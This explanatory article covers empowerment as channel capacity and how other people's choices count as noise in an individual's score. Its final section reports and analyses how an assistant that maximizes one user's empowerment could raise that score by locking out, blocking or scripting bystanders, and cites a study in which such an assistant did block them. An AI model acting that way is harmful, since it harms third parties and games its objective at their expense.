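# Other people's choices as noise in measures of individual empowerment

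## Empowerment as the capacity of a channel from actions to outcomes

Empowerment is a measure of how much control an agent (a person, an animal or a machine) has over its own future. It comes from information theory, the mathematics of sending messages over unreliable channels. The agent's possible actions are treated as the messages sent, and the later state of the world as what is received. Empowerment is the largest amount of information, in bits, that can pass from the actions to that later state. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv of the University of Hertfordshire introduced the measure in 2005 as an all-purpose drive for artificial creatures. Since 2020 researchers have also used it as a goal for AI assistants, which act to increase the empowerment of the person they serve.

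Most of this work has dealt with a single agent, or with one person and one assistant. When several people act in the same environment, one person's unpredictable actions make the outcomes of another's actions less predictable. An assistant that maximizes one person's empowerment score can therefore raise it by blocking the others or making them predictable.

### Entropy, mutual information and capacity

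Entropy measures uncertainty. If a quantity X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, eight equally likely outcomes have log₂ 8 = 3 bits, and a certain outcome has 0. Mutual information measures how far knowledge of one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For actions A and later states S it is

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A),

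where H(S | A) is the uncertainty about the state that remains, on average, for someone who knows the action.

Mutual information depends on how often the agent picks each action. Channel capacity removes that dependence. It holds fixed the channel p(s | a), which is the table of probabilities of each outcome given each action, and takes the largest mutual information over all ways of spreading probability across the actions:

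C = max over p(a) of I(A; S).

Suppose a person is in a hall with eight buttons, each of which opens a different door. If the person presses the buttons equally often, H(S) is 3 bits and H(S | A) is 0, so the capacity is 3 bits. If every button opens the same door instead, H(S) is 0, and so is the capacity. Having more buttons therefore doesn't in itself increase capacity. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv) makes the same point with an agent that has a hundred actions but no control, because it perceives the same result from all of them. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) shows that when chance plays no part, capacity is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes the agent can reach.

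The term H(S | A) measures noise, the variation in the outcome that the person's actions do not explain. Suppose a light switch does what it should nine times in ten and the opposite otherwise. If the switch is up half the time, the lamp is on half the time, so H(S) is 1 bit. Knowing the switch's position still leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the lamp, which is H(S | A), so the capacity is 0.53 bits. If the switch works only five times in ten, the lamp varies as much as before, but the capacity is zero and the person has no empowerment.

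The amount of noise also depends on what the person knows. Suppose a staircase lamp has a switch at each end of the stairs and is on when the two settings differ. If the far switch is equally likely to be up or down and the person at the near switch cannot tell which, the near setting carries no information about the lamp, and the score is 0 bits. If the person knows the far switch's setting, the score is 1 bit. Salge and colleagues credit Philippe Capdepuy with the general rule that knowledge of the surrounding state can raise average empowerment but never lower it.

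### The 2005 definition, its horizon and its outcomes

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, applied this apparatus to an agent with an actuator, through which it acts, and a sensor. They imagined an agent with "free will" that can perform any sequence of n actions from time t, and asked how much information about the sequence could turn up in its sensor at time t + n. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel:

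E = max over p(aₜ, …, aₜ₊ₙ₋₁) of I(Aₜ, …, Aₜ₊ₙ₋₁ ; Sₜ₊ₙ).

Researchers usually compute it separately for each starting state, so that it gives every situation a score.

The number n is the horizon. On an endless grid where an agent can step in four directions or stay put, and senses its own position, Klyubin and colleagues found an n-step empowerment of log₂(2n² + 2n + 1). That is 2.3 bits for one step (5 reachable cells), 3.7 for two steps (13 cells) and 5.9 for five (61 cells). *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) describes the horizon as the measure's foresight. An object that the agent could manipulate does not affect the score while it is out of reach, but the score jumps once the horizon is long enough to include it.

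The definition also requires choosing which part of the future counts as the outcome. Turning a page with the left hand and turning it with the right are the same action if only the visible page matters, but different actions if the feel of the moving hand matters too. The grid experiments show how much this choice can affect the score. An immovable box lowers a nearby agent's five-step score from 5.93 bits to as little as 5.86, because it blocks some paths. A box that the agent can push raises the score to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent now controls the box's position as well as its own. But if the agent's sensor leaves out the pushable box's position, the score is 5.93 bits everywhere, as if there were no box.

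The 2005 papers counted only what the agent perceives as the outcome. Work on assistants more often uses the later state of the whole environment. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) specifies the outcome in the formula with a matrix that selects the components of the state an agent seeks to control. Readers need to know the horizon and the outcome used to interpret an empowerment value in bits.

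### Empowerment and what people actually do

The maximum over p(a) depends on what the agent could do, not on how the agent behaves. In the hall with eight doors, the maximizing distribution gives every button the same probability, but a resident who leaves by the same door every morning still has 3 bits of empowerment, because the other seven doors would have opened. Klyubin and colleagues describe removing the agent's controller and studying the "empty shell" that is left. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) likewise uses the maximizing distribution to score a state, not to predict what the human will do.

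Empowerment can still guide behaviour in a second step. An agent computes the empowerment of each state it could bring about, then heads for the state with the highest value. In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014), agents in a Minecraft-like block world rebuilt their surroundings on this principle alone.

Many recent papers drop the maximization and use effective empowerment, the mutual information between actions and later states under one given way of acting. The resident who always takes the same door has an effective empowerment of 0 bits. Someone who leaves a perfectly reliable light switch up nine times in ten has an empowerment of 1 bit but an effective empowerment of 0.47 bits. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) explain the difference with a robot on a hill that is easier to descend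 than to climb. A robot that seeks high empowerment climbs to the top, where every route down is open to it, while one that maximizes effective empowerment walks down in different directions. Ji and colleagues note that researchers sometimes conflate the two quantities.

Effective empowerment can never exceed empowerment, because empowerment is its maximum over all ways of acting. Effective empowerment can change even when nothing in the world has changed, rising if a person starts to act more erratically and falling if they settle on a plan. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that rational pursuit of a goal tends towards deterministic behaviour, while a high information score requires randomness. A low effective empowerment score may therefore mean that a person has no control or that they have made up their mind.

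### Fixed plans and responsive ones

The 2005 definition is open-loop, meaning that the agent fixes the whole sequence of actions in advance and carries it out without responding to what it observes. People, however, adjust their actions to what they see. Suppose a person faces two doors, one of which, chosen at random, is locked, and the only outcome counted is whether they get through. If they must commit to an action beforehand, they can guarantee failure by staying put but have at most an even chance of success, so the capacity is 0.32 bits. If they can see which door is open before moving, they can bring about either outcome at will, so the capacity is 1 bit.

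Salge and colleagues expected that closed-loop scoring, in which later actions may respond to what the agent has seen, would make little difference in most settings. *Variational Intrinsic Control* (2016) gave a counterexample. In its grid world, an agent that follows a fixed sequence of actions from the centre faces a risk of being reset that grows rapidly with the length of the sequence. The open-loop score therefore falls as the horizon lengthens, and it is highest in a corridor in one corner. The centre is better under closed-loop scoring, so an agent that relied on the open-loop score would head for the wrong part of the map.

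When an agent responds to what it observes, its actions depend on earlier states as well as affecting later ones, so the formula has to separate the two directions. Capdepuy used directed information, which sums over time steps the information that the actions so far give about the next state, beyond what earlier states already give. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) treats this as the right starting point, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use it for human empowerment, reasoning that people observe the state as they act. The closed-loop score is never lower than the open-loop one.

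### Computing the score

The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm is the standard method for computing the capacity when there are finitely many actions and outcomes. It starts by giving every action the same probability. For each action, it then computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions, of that action's outcome distribution from the average outcome distribution over all actions. It multiplies the action's probability by two to the power of that divergence in bits, rescales the probabilities to sum to one, and repeats. Actions with distinctive outcomes gain probability, and the average of the divergences, weighted by these probabilities, converges on the capacity.

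The size of the table limits exact calculation, since five possible moves make 3,125 sequences over five steps and nearly ten million over ten. Larger problems call for approximations, some of them crude. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) used the variance of the final states in randomly simulated futures, a shortcut they say assumes uniform noise and a strong signal. Variance includes variation from any source, so the shortcut is a poor guide to empowerment wherever much of the variation comes from something other than the person's own actions.

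### Why an assistant might maximize it

An assistant normally has to work out what a person wants, and a wrong guess can do harm. Du and colleagues proposed in 2020 that the assistant instead increase the person's empowerment, without guessing their goal. In their example, a robot operates four doors and the person is heading for door C. A robot that wrongly infers B opens the wrong door, while one that maximizes the person's empowerment opens both B and C. Opening A or D would not increase the person's empowerment, because A is too small for the person and D leads to the same place as C.

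They compared the two approaches on a grid where four heavy blocks hemmed in a simulated person and only the assistant could move the blocks. Over 100 trials, goal inference with two candidate goals, one of them correct, succeeded every time and took 2.6 steps on average. Success fell to 55% when neither candidate was the true goal, and to 50% when every cell was a candidate. Goal inference failed when the assistant moved a block onto the goal. The empowerment assistant succeeded in every trial but took 4.8 steps. An assistant should therefore use goal inference when it has a short list of goals that includes the correct one, and the case for empowerment depends on such lists being rare.

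*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) moved the approach to effective empowerment because an assistant can observe how the person behaves now but has no samples of the many other ways the person might behave. Neural-network estimates made the objective workable in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. The paper also proved that, over long enough horizons, effective empowerment gives a lower bound on the person's average reward, provided that the person's possible goals are spread evenly over all states. Ellis, Myers and colleagues trained language models as coding assistants on the same idea in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025). Their assistant completes code for as long as the continuation is predictable and stops where the programmer faces a real decision. In a study with 18 people, participants preferred it to a strong baseline 78% of the time.

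The guarantee depends heavily on goals being evenly spread. Ji and colleagues proved a similar guarantee for worlds with finitely many states and showed that it fails when some kinds of reward are more likely than others, as they surely are for real people. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues constructed worlds in which a panel of toggles that serves no human purpose has a higher capacity than an interface through which the person could reach every goal they might have. Measures built on attainable goals aim to avoid this fault.

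### Other people in the channel

The assistants of 2020 to 2024 served one simulated or real person at a time. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) observe in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* that earlier research on such assistants either paired the assistant with a single user or treated the user and other people as adversaries. The channel p(s | a) contains only the user's actions and the outcomes. In a shared world, the outcome also depends on what other people do, so whoever computes the score must include those actions in the channel as noise, expected behaviour or known facts.

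How the calculation treats other people's choices can decide the result, even when the physical setup stays the same. Suppose a second person at the far end of the staircase is free to set the other switch after the first person has set theirs. The first person has 0 bits of control over the lamp if the calculation treats the second person's choice as a coin toss, and 1 bit if it treats that choice as known.

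## Deciding how other people enter the calculation

Suppose Alice and Bob are the two people at the staircase lamp. The lamp is off at first, and flipping either switch changes it. Alice and Bob each decide once, at the same moment, whether to flip their own switch, and the outcome is whether the lamp is lit afterwards. The two people and their numbers are invented, but *Perception-Action Loops of Multiple Agents* (Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv, 2012) analyses the same channel under the name XOR, after the logical operation that gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

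### Alice's score beside an unpredictable Bob

Suppose Bob flips with probability q, whatever Alice does. If Alice leaves her switch alone, the lamp ends up lit with probability q. If she flips, it ends up lit with probability 1 − q. Either way, someone who knows Alice's action still faces two possible outcomes with probabilities q and 1 − q. The remaining uncertainty H(S | A) is therefore the binary entropy

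h(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q).

This term is the same however often Alice flips, so she maximizes the mutual information by making H(S) as large as possible. If she flips half the time, the lamp is lit half the time for every value of q, and H(S) reaches its maximum of 1 bit. Her capacity is

C = 1 − h(q).

Alice scores 1 bit if Bob never flips, 0.53 if he flips one time in ten, 0.19 if he flips one time in four, and 0 if he flips half the time. The formula is symmetrical, so she also scores 1 bit if Bob always flips, because she can use her switch the other way round. Bob's activity lowers Alice's score only if it is unpredictable.

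Alice's score falls fastest when Bob first becomes unpredictable. It drops by 0.47 bits when he goes from never flipping to flipping one time in ten, but by only 0.03 bits when he goes from four times in ten to five. The score also falls much faster than her rate of success. When Bob flips one time in four, Alice can still get the lamp she wants three times in four, yet she scores less than a fifth of a bit.

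### A continuous version

Many actions vary in strength. For a second invented example, suppose Alice and Bob each have a dial for the same heater, and the change in room temperature is

temperature change = Alice's adjustment + Bob's adjustment + draught.

The draught is random, with a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution and a variance of 1. Engineers measure the strength of such actions by their power, the average of their squares. Without a limit on power, Alice could make her actions strong enough to overcome any noise and her capacity would be infinite, so each person's power is limited to 15.

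For a given power, a Gaussian signal has the largest entropy, and the entropy of a Gaussian with variance v is ½ log₂(2πe v). If Alice's power is P and the variance of everything else is N, subtracting the entropy of the noise from the entropy of the total gives

C = ½ log₂(1 + P/N).

When Alice is alone in the room, she scores ½ log₂(1 + 15/1) = 2 bits, equivalent to a reliable choice among four temperatures. If Bob is also there, making Gaussian adjustments at full power, N rises from 1 to 16 and her score falls to ½ log₂(1 + 15/16) = 0.48 bits.

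Here too, Alice loses empowerment because Bob is unpredictable. If he always turned his dial up by 3.87 degrees, he would also use a power of 15, but he would shift every outcome by the same amount and Alice would keep her 2 bits. Unlike in the lamp example, Bob cannot reduce her score to zero just by adding noise. At ten times his original power, he would still leave her 0.07 bits.

### Four models of Bob

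These scores depend on which assumption about Bob the scorer (the person or program that computes them) chooses. The table gives Alice's lamp score in bits under four such assumptions, for each of three ways Bob might actually behave.

| Scorer's model of Bob | Bob never flips | Bob flips one time in ten | Bob flips half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted behaviour | 1 | 0.53 | 0 |
| Fixed randomness, at even odds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
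| Conditional on Bob's action | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Worst case | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the first model produces a score that changes with Bob's habits. The fixed-randomness and worst-case rows give the same result for the lamp, but they are based on different assumptions and can give different results in other cases.

### Predicted behaviour

The predicted-behaviour model averages over what the scorer expects Bob to do. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use it to score a human who acts alongside a robot. They replace the real transition probabilities P with an average over the robot's possible actions, each weighted by how likely the robot is to take it in the current state:

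p(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π(b | s) P(s′ | s, a, b).

Here a is the action of the person being scored, b is the other agent's action, and π is the other agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions. For the lamp, the policy is the number q, and the score is 1 − h(q).

This is the natural model for estimating what Alice can achieve in the household as it is, provided the scorer has good records of Bob's behaviour and expects it to continue. Errors in predicting Bob's behaviour carry over to the score. If the scorer believes that Bob flips one time in ten when he really flips half the time, Alice's score is 0.53 bits, although she has no control over the lamp.

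The score also depends on what information the scorer uses to predict Bob's action. Suppose Bob always flips after eight in the evening and never before, and half of all occasions fall after eight. A scorer who ignores the time sees random flips and gives Alice 0 bits, while one who checks the clock can predict every flip and gives her 1 bit. So whether Bob's action counts as a free choice, meaning one the model cannot predict, depends on the model as well as on Bob. The 1-bit score describes Alice's own position only if she can see the clock too.

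### Fixed randomness

Under the fixed-randomness model, the scorer assigns Bob the same probability distribution regardless of what he does, usually even odds over his available actions. Alice then scores 0 bits even if Bob hasn't touched his switch for years. In the heater example, if the scorer assumes that Bob makes Gaussian adjustments at full power, Alice scores 0.48 bits even if he never uses his dial.

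The model suits a scorer who has no data on Bob, or who wants to compare two buildings regardless of their current residents' habits. The score depends on Bob's options but not on his behaviour. If someone disconnects his switch, Alice's score rises from 0 to 1 bit.

This model's weak point is that the score depends on how the scorer lists the actions over which the probability is evenly spread. If Bob's list is "flip" and "don't flip", Alice scores 0 bits. If it is "flip", "sit down", "read" and "leave", only one action in four affects the lamp, and she scores 0.19 bits. With ten actions, one of them a flip, she scores 0.53 bits, although the room is the same in all three cases. A scorer who uses this model should report the list and check whether splitting or merging actions changes the ranking of the situations being compared.

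Shah and colleagues treat the other agents' actions as noise. They find the distribution of that noise by computing an equilibrium, in which each agent's way of acting maximizes its own score given the others', rather than using observed habits or a fixed distribution. However, when an agent compares its possible next moves to choose one, the calculation sets everyone else's next action to zero, so the other agents count as inactive for that step and as a source of noise afterwards.

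### Conditional empowerment

Conditional empowerment takes Bob's action as known. The scorer computes Alice's capacity separately for each action Bob might take and then averages the results:

C(A → S | B) = Σ_b p(b) max over p(a | b) of I(A; S | B = b).

Alice controls the lamp whether or not Bob flips, although her switch works the other way round if he does. Both cases give 1 bit, so the average is 1 bit for every q. In the heater example, known adjustments by Bob only shift the temperature scale, and Alice scores 2 bits.

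The conditional score differs from the predicted-behaviour score in the order of averaging and computing capacity. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) explains this difference for states of the world in general. One can average the channel over the states and then compute a single capacity, or compute a capacity for each state and then average the capacities. If Bob's action is part of the state, the first order gives the predicted-behaviour score and the second gives the conditional score. The first order discards Alice's influence whenever its direction depends on what Bob does.

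When Alice and Bob act independently, a short identity shows how much the two approaches differ for any one way of acting:

I(A; S | B) = I(A; S) + I(A; B | S).

The last term measures how much Bob's action reveals about Alice's to someone who has already seen the lamp. If Alice flips half the time, this term equals h(q), the amount that Bob's unpredictability took away.

Whether that restored amount is control depends on who knows Bob's action. Suppose Bob flips a coin to decide what to do with his switch, and Alice wants the lamp on so that she can read. The lamp ends up on half the time whether or not she flips her switch. Afterwards, a scorer who knows Bob's action can work out Alice's from the state of the lamp, so conditional empowerment is 1 bit, even though Alice could not have improved her chance of having light.

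The higher score is defensible because Alice's action did make a difference. Whatever Bob did, the lamp would have ended up in the other state if she had acted differently. That matters to someone investigating what caused the outcome or checking whether her switch is connected. But it doesn't help Alice choose an outcome, because she doesn't know which of her actions will produce it. A measure of her ability to get what she wants should therefore not condition on facts she lacks.

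Capdepuy and colleagues reached the same restriction in their 2012 paper. They point out that an agent cannot know what another agent is doing at that moment unless both actions draw on a common source it can access. They therefore also compute rates conditional on the shared information alone. Suppose Bob tosses his coin early and leaves a note about his plan that is right nine times in ten. Once Alice has read the note, her remaining uncertainty about Bob's action is h(0.1), or about 0.47 bits, and her score rises from 0 to 0.53 bits. It would reach 1 bit if the note were always right.

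### Worst case

A worst-case score measures how much control Alice is sure to have whatever Bob does. Information theorists study this as the arbitrarily varying channel, in which an opponent can change the channel's state from one use to the next. The usual setting is radio jamming, but the same mathematics applies when Bob is hostile and controls the other switch.

In the lamp example, Bob can flip at random with even odds and leave Alice with 0 bits. He can also defeat her by imitation. Seitz and Nötzel (2025), in *Detecting Symmetrizability in Physical Systems*, give the general condition for zero capacity. Let W(y | x, s) be the probability of outcome y when the sender chooses x and the opponent chooses s. The capacity is zero if the opponent has a randomized strategy U such that, for all x, x′ and y,

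Σ_s W(y | x, s) U(s | x′) = Σ_s W(y | x′, s) U(s | x).

Here x′ is an input that the opponent pretends to send. If the equation holds, an observer cannot tell whether the sender chose x and the opponent imitated x′, or the sender chose x′ and the opponent imitated x. Bob satisfies the equation by flipping whenever an imaginary second Alice would flip. The lamp is then lit if exactly one of the two Alices flips, so swapping them does not affect it. *Entanglement-Enabled Communication* (2019) extends the result to unreliable switches. An opponent who can choose between a two-valued channel with error rate ν and one with error rate 1 − ν always has a strategy that satisfies the equation.

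In the heater example, "worst case" can mean two things. If Bob only tries to minimize the mutual information, he does best with Gaussian noise at full power, and Alice keeps 0.48 bits. If Alice has to get messages through reliably over many uses, Bob can do more damage by imitating her. Seitz and Nötzel give the capacity without the draught as ½ log₂(1 + E/P) when the sender's power E exceeds the opponent's power P, and as 0 otherwise. Alice therefore scores 0 when both have power 15, but would score about half a bit if she had slightly more power than Bob.

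*Myopic adversaries in the Gaussian channel* (2012) limits this zero to cases where the sender and receiver share no randomness. If Alice and the person reading the thermometer share a secret random key, Bob can no longer imitate her, and 0.48 bits is attainable again.

Worst-case scoring suits security problems and guarantees that must hold against an enemy. It is too pessimistic for ordinary neighbours, because it gives Alice a zero whether her housemate is a saboteur or never goes near the switch. It also produces more zeros as other people gain options. Seitz and Nötzel generated ten thousand random channels for each setting, all with four inputs and four outputs. Channels on which the opponent could force a zero first appeared when the opponent had seven actions, as they had expected from counting equations and unknowns.

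A scorer also has to check whether the condition holds. Earlier work that Seitz and Nötzel cite proves that no algorithm can decide this exactly for every channel. Seitz and Nötzel show that a version allowing a small error is a linear program solvable in polynomial time, although the computation grows quickly with the number of actions open to the opponent.

### Taking turns

All the scores so far assume that Alice and Bob act at the same moment. If Bob instead acts first and Alice sees the lamp before she decides, she can leave it in whichever state she likes, so her score for the final state is 1 bit for every q. She learns what she needs to know about Bob's move by looking at the lamp, so conditional empowerment now describes her real control.

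Bob's score for the final state depends on how Alice responds. He has 0 bits if she sets the lamp to suit herself, regardless of what he did, and 1 bit if she always leaves it alone. Whoever moves last controls the lamp, so the other person has only as much influence as the last mover allows.

If Bob moves last, q is no longer enough to describe him, because he may react to what Alice has done. If he always flips, she still has 1 bit. If he turns the lamp on whenever he finds it off, he is just as predictable, but the lamp ends up lit whatever Alice does, so she has 0 bits. A predictable Bob therefore leaves Alice's empowerment intact only if his action does not depend on hers. A scorer who holds Bob's action fixed while varying Alice's would miss this and give her 1 bit. The scorer has to predict Bob's response to each state of the lamp, as the policy π(b | s) allows.

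Scores for the final state also depend on where the horizon falls. If Alice and Bob keep alternating and each sets the lamp to suit themselves, Alice's score switches between 1 and 0 each time the horizon grows by one turn. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues avoid this by counting the whole sequence of states as the outcome. With one turn each, Bob and Alice then both have 1 bit of directed information, Bob for determining the lamp's state between his turn and Alice's, and Alice for determining it afterwards. Counting the whole sequence is better if the time in between matters to people, for example if Bob wants to climb the stairs before Alice turns out the light.

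Turn-taking also creates correlations that do not come from control. Suppose Bob flips the lamp's switch at random, and Alice then always turns the lamp off if it is on. Her action matches the lamp's earlier state perfectly, so the two share 1 bit of information, but that bit flowed from the lamp to Alice. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* states that, in general, the mutual information between an agent's actions and its observations is the sum of the information flowing in each direction. Using this total to measure effective empowerment would credit Alice with 1 bit of influence for reacting to Bob.

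In the heater example, Alice would recover her 2 bits by moving second, provided she knew Bob's whole series of adjustments before she began. She would not need to cancel them, which would use up her entire power of 15 and leave none for choosing a temperature. A classic result called "writing on dirty paper" shows that if the sender knows the interference in advance, a suitable code achieves the same rate as if there were none, even though the receiver does not know the interference. *An Achievability Scheme for the Compound Channel with State Noncausally Available* (2010) applies this result to more complicated channels.

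### Noise and obstruction

Bob cannot block Alice's switch, so he affects her only through uncertainty. People who share a physical space can also get in each other's way. In the 2012 paper, Capdepuy and colleagues place two agents, A and B, on neighbouring tiles of a corridor, with A on the left. Both move at the same time, one tile left or right, and neither can enter a tile if the other stays on it. The outcome is the position of both agents.

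Random moves by B don't reduce A's score. If A goes left, it always ends up one tile further left. If A goes right, it either follows B or collides with it and stays put. A's choice can always be inferred from the final positions, so A has 1 bit whatever B does.

The result changes if both agents may also stand still. Under the same rules, A has three distinguishable outcomes if B reliably moves away, which gives log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. If B reliably stands still, A's attempt to go right has the same result as staying put, so A has 1 bit. B is predictable in both cases, but it removes one of A's options by standing still. Conditional empowerment reflects this loss, averaging between 1 and 1.58 bits depending on how often B moves away. The lamp example is a special case, where the score stays at 1 bit because nothing Bob does limits what Alice can do.

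Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv studied this kind of constraint earlier, in *Maximization of Potential Information Flow as a Universal Utility for Collective Behaviour* (2007). They asked when two agents gain control by being together. They put two agents on an 8-by-8 grid whose opposite edges were joined. Each agent moved one tile per step, and a move failed if it would have made their bodies overlap. The researchers varied the bodies from a size at which collisions were impossible to large L-shapes. Each agent sensed its own position, and the researchers varied how much it could also sense of the other's, from 0 to 6 bits. They added noise to the sensors and gave equal weight to every starting position and every action of the other agent, which makes this a fixed-randomness score.

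Interaction and shared information raised empowerment only in combination. When the agents could collide, each additional bit of information about the other's position increased empowerment. Larger bodies also increased it, until the agents blocked each other so often that it fell. Capdepuy and colleagues concluded that agents driven by empowerment would have a reason to interact and share information.

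Much of this result comes from how they computed the score. They used what they call blind empowerment, which averages over starting positions before computing the capacity. An agent that might have started anywhere is equally likely to end up anywhere, whichever way it moves, so its own final position carries no information about its action. Only collisions make some arrangements of the two bodies more likely after one move than after another, and only an agent that senses the other's position can detect the difference. The resulting scores were below 0.02 bits, whereas an agent that knew its starting tile, had noiseless sensors and met no obstacles would score 2 bits for its four possible moves. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that people gain control by constraining each other.

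In a second experiment, up to about a hundred agents moved at random on a larger grid, each occupying one tile. Each agent sensed only how many others were nearby in each of four directions. Empowerment was lowest when the grid was nearly empty or nearly full, and highest in between. Capdepuy and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between freedom and mutual constraint, in which agents in a crowd cannot move and agents in a sparse, random world find little structure to use.

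They also computed the score separately for each sensor reading before averaging, so that an agent could adapt its actions to what it sensed. The best density then depended on the sensor's range, whereas for blind empowerment it was the same for all three sensors. Control declines at high density, as expected for any agent that cannot move. The decline at low density depends on the choice of outcome, because an agent that senses only its neighbours has nothing to influence when there are none. If the outcome included the agent's own position, a lone agent would score well.

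In the third experiment, a thousand agents shared a 100-by-100 grid, and each sensed the number of agents in the 7-by-7 square around it. After every million moves, the experimenters recomputed the empowerment of each sensor reading from all the data so far. The agents then moved towards the readings with the highest scores, rather than at random as before. This is a predicted-behaviour score with feedback, since the scores depend on the agents' past behaviour and determine what they do next.

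The agents formed dense clusters, membrane-like rings, and groups that alternated between high and low density. In one run, empowerment rose rapidly between about the 65th and 130th rounds, as the agents organized themselves into clusters, although it stayed below 0.007 bits. Capdepuy and colleagues suggest that the structures reinforced the behaviour that had produced them, but none lasted. The grid and the rules of movement stayed the same, so the rise came entirely from changes in how the agents behaved, and a fixed-randomness score would not have detected it.

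## When raising one person's score means suppressing or scripting others

Suppose an assistant acts to maximize Alice's empowerment score, and Bob is a bystander, a person in the same world whose score the assistant is not built to raise. The assistant can raise Alice's score by interfering with Bob if three premises hold:

- Bob's action affects an outcome that counts in Alice's score.
- The scoring treats Bob's action as noise, which makes the results of Alice's own actions harder to tell apart.
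- The assistant can change Bob's action or its effect so that the calculation contains less noise.

The assistant can interfere with Bob in two ways. Suppression removes his actions or their effects, for example by blocking him or moving him elsewhere. Scripting leaves him able to act but makes his actions predictable, or makes them depend reliably on someone else's. The assistant won't necessarily do either, because another action might raise the score more, or Alice might need Bob's help.

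### What each model of Bob leaves to gain

In an invented example, a hall opens onto eight study rooms. Bob enters one and closes the door. Alice, who didn't see which, either tries a room or stays in the hall. If she tries Bob's room, she ends up back in the hall. The outcome is where Alice ends up. Without Bob, she can choose any of nine outcomes, so she scores log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits. The table gives her score in bits under three models of Bob.

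| Scorer's model of Bob | Bob picks a room at random | Bob always takes room 1 | Bob has no access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted behaviour | 2.63 | 3.00 | 3.17 |
| Fixed randomness, at even odds | 2.63 | 2.63 | 3.17 |
| Conditional on Bob's room | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.17 |

All three premises hold under the predicted-behaviour model. If Bob starts out choosing at random, the assistant gains 0.37 bits by scripting him (persuading him to keep to room 1) and 0.54 bits by suppressing him (locking him out).

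The fixed-randomness model leaves out Bob's habits, so scripting him gains nothing. Locking him out still gains 0.54 bits, because a lock changes what he can do. The result depends on whether the scorer's simulation includes the intervention. If the simulated Bob keeps moving at random after the assistant freezes the real one, freezing him gains nothing. Yang and colleagues suggest that this is why their empowerment-maximizing assistant had less incentive to freeze bystanders, although it still blocked them in other ways.

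Conditional empowerment treats Bob's room as known, so his choice is no longer noise and scripting him doesn't raise Alice's score. But locking him out still raises it by 0.17 bits, because he otherwise takes up a room that Alice could have used.

The scorer can also remove the incentive by excluding everything Bob affects from the outcome. If the score counted only which book Alice takes from her bag, the assistant would have no reason to interfere with Bob, but the score would be useless for judging her access to the rooms. Another option is to limit the assistant's powers, for example by giving it no control over the locks.

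The assistant could also hang a sign on Bob's door. Alice would then know which room to avoid, and her score would rise to 3 bits without any effect on Bob. But scripting Bob raises the predicted-behaviour score by the same amount, so the objective gives the assistant no reason to prefer the sign, and it will choose whichever is easier.

An agent that maximizes its own empowerment can act differently depending on how it models the other person. *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) describes a dungeon game in which a computer-controlled companion maximized its own empowerment beside a human player. The companion's model gave equal probability to all the player's actions, including shooting the companion, so it kept out of the player's line of fire. When the researchers changed the model to rule out the player killing the companion, the companion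 became less inclined to flee, even though they had changed nothing about the player.

The incentive to suppress or script others also depends on using mutual information, which subtracts unexplained variation from total variation. *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) trains a helper to increase the variety of states open to another agent. With a plain measure of variety, the helper could succeed just by acting randomly, so the paper treats the helper's actions as known when computing the score. A bystander's random actions would also inflate plain variety, so an assistant that maximized it would gain by making bystanders more erratic.

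In *Information is Power*, Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021) rewarded agents only for predictability, training them to minimize the entropy of the states they encountered. The agents learned to find moving objects and take control of them. This objective is not empowerment, since it gives no credit for having a choice of outcomes, but the result shows that a learning system can discover without instruction how to make its surroundings predictable.

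### Separating noise from competition

When Bob picks a study room at random, his presence lowers Alice's score by 0.54 bits. Competition accounts for 0.17 bits, which she would lose even if she knew which room he had taken, because he still occupies one. The other 0.37 bits come from noise, because she doesn't know which room he has taken. A scorer can make the same split in other cases by computing the score without the other person, with that person's action known, and with it unknown.

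The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Better information can eliminate the cost of noise but not the cost of competition.

*Empowerment and State-dependent Noise* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) compared the two losses in a simulation. Two discs with a radius of 15 centimetres moved across a flat surface, and the first could turn by up to 45 degrees at each step. The second turned at random, moved straight ahead or stayed still. The first disc's model correctly predicted the second's behaviour except when it was random. From each starting position, the researchers simulated 625 four-step sequences of turns ten times each and scored the first disc's control over its own final position and speed.

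At starting positions from which a collision was possible but not certain, the score fell substantially if the second disc moved at random, much less if it moved straight ahead, and only slightly if it was fixed. When the first disc could steer towards higher scores, it collided with the random disc on only three of the plotted trajectories, but with the straight-moving disc on most of them. In this world, the second disc lowered the score mainly by being unpredictable and only slightly by being in the way.

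That result depends on the collisions being harmless. The discs bounced off each other undamaged, and discs that overlapped at the start scored higher in places because the rebound gave the first disc extra speed to steer with. Salge and colleagues note that if collisions slowed the disc or broke its motors, it would avoid all of them. They also suggest that contact with an unpredictable agent might be beneficial over a longer horizon, if the first agent learned to predict the other. An assistant with a short horizon would miss that benefit and keep its user away from strangers.

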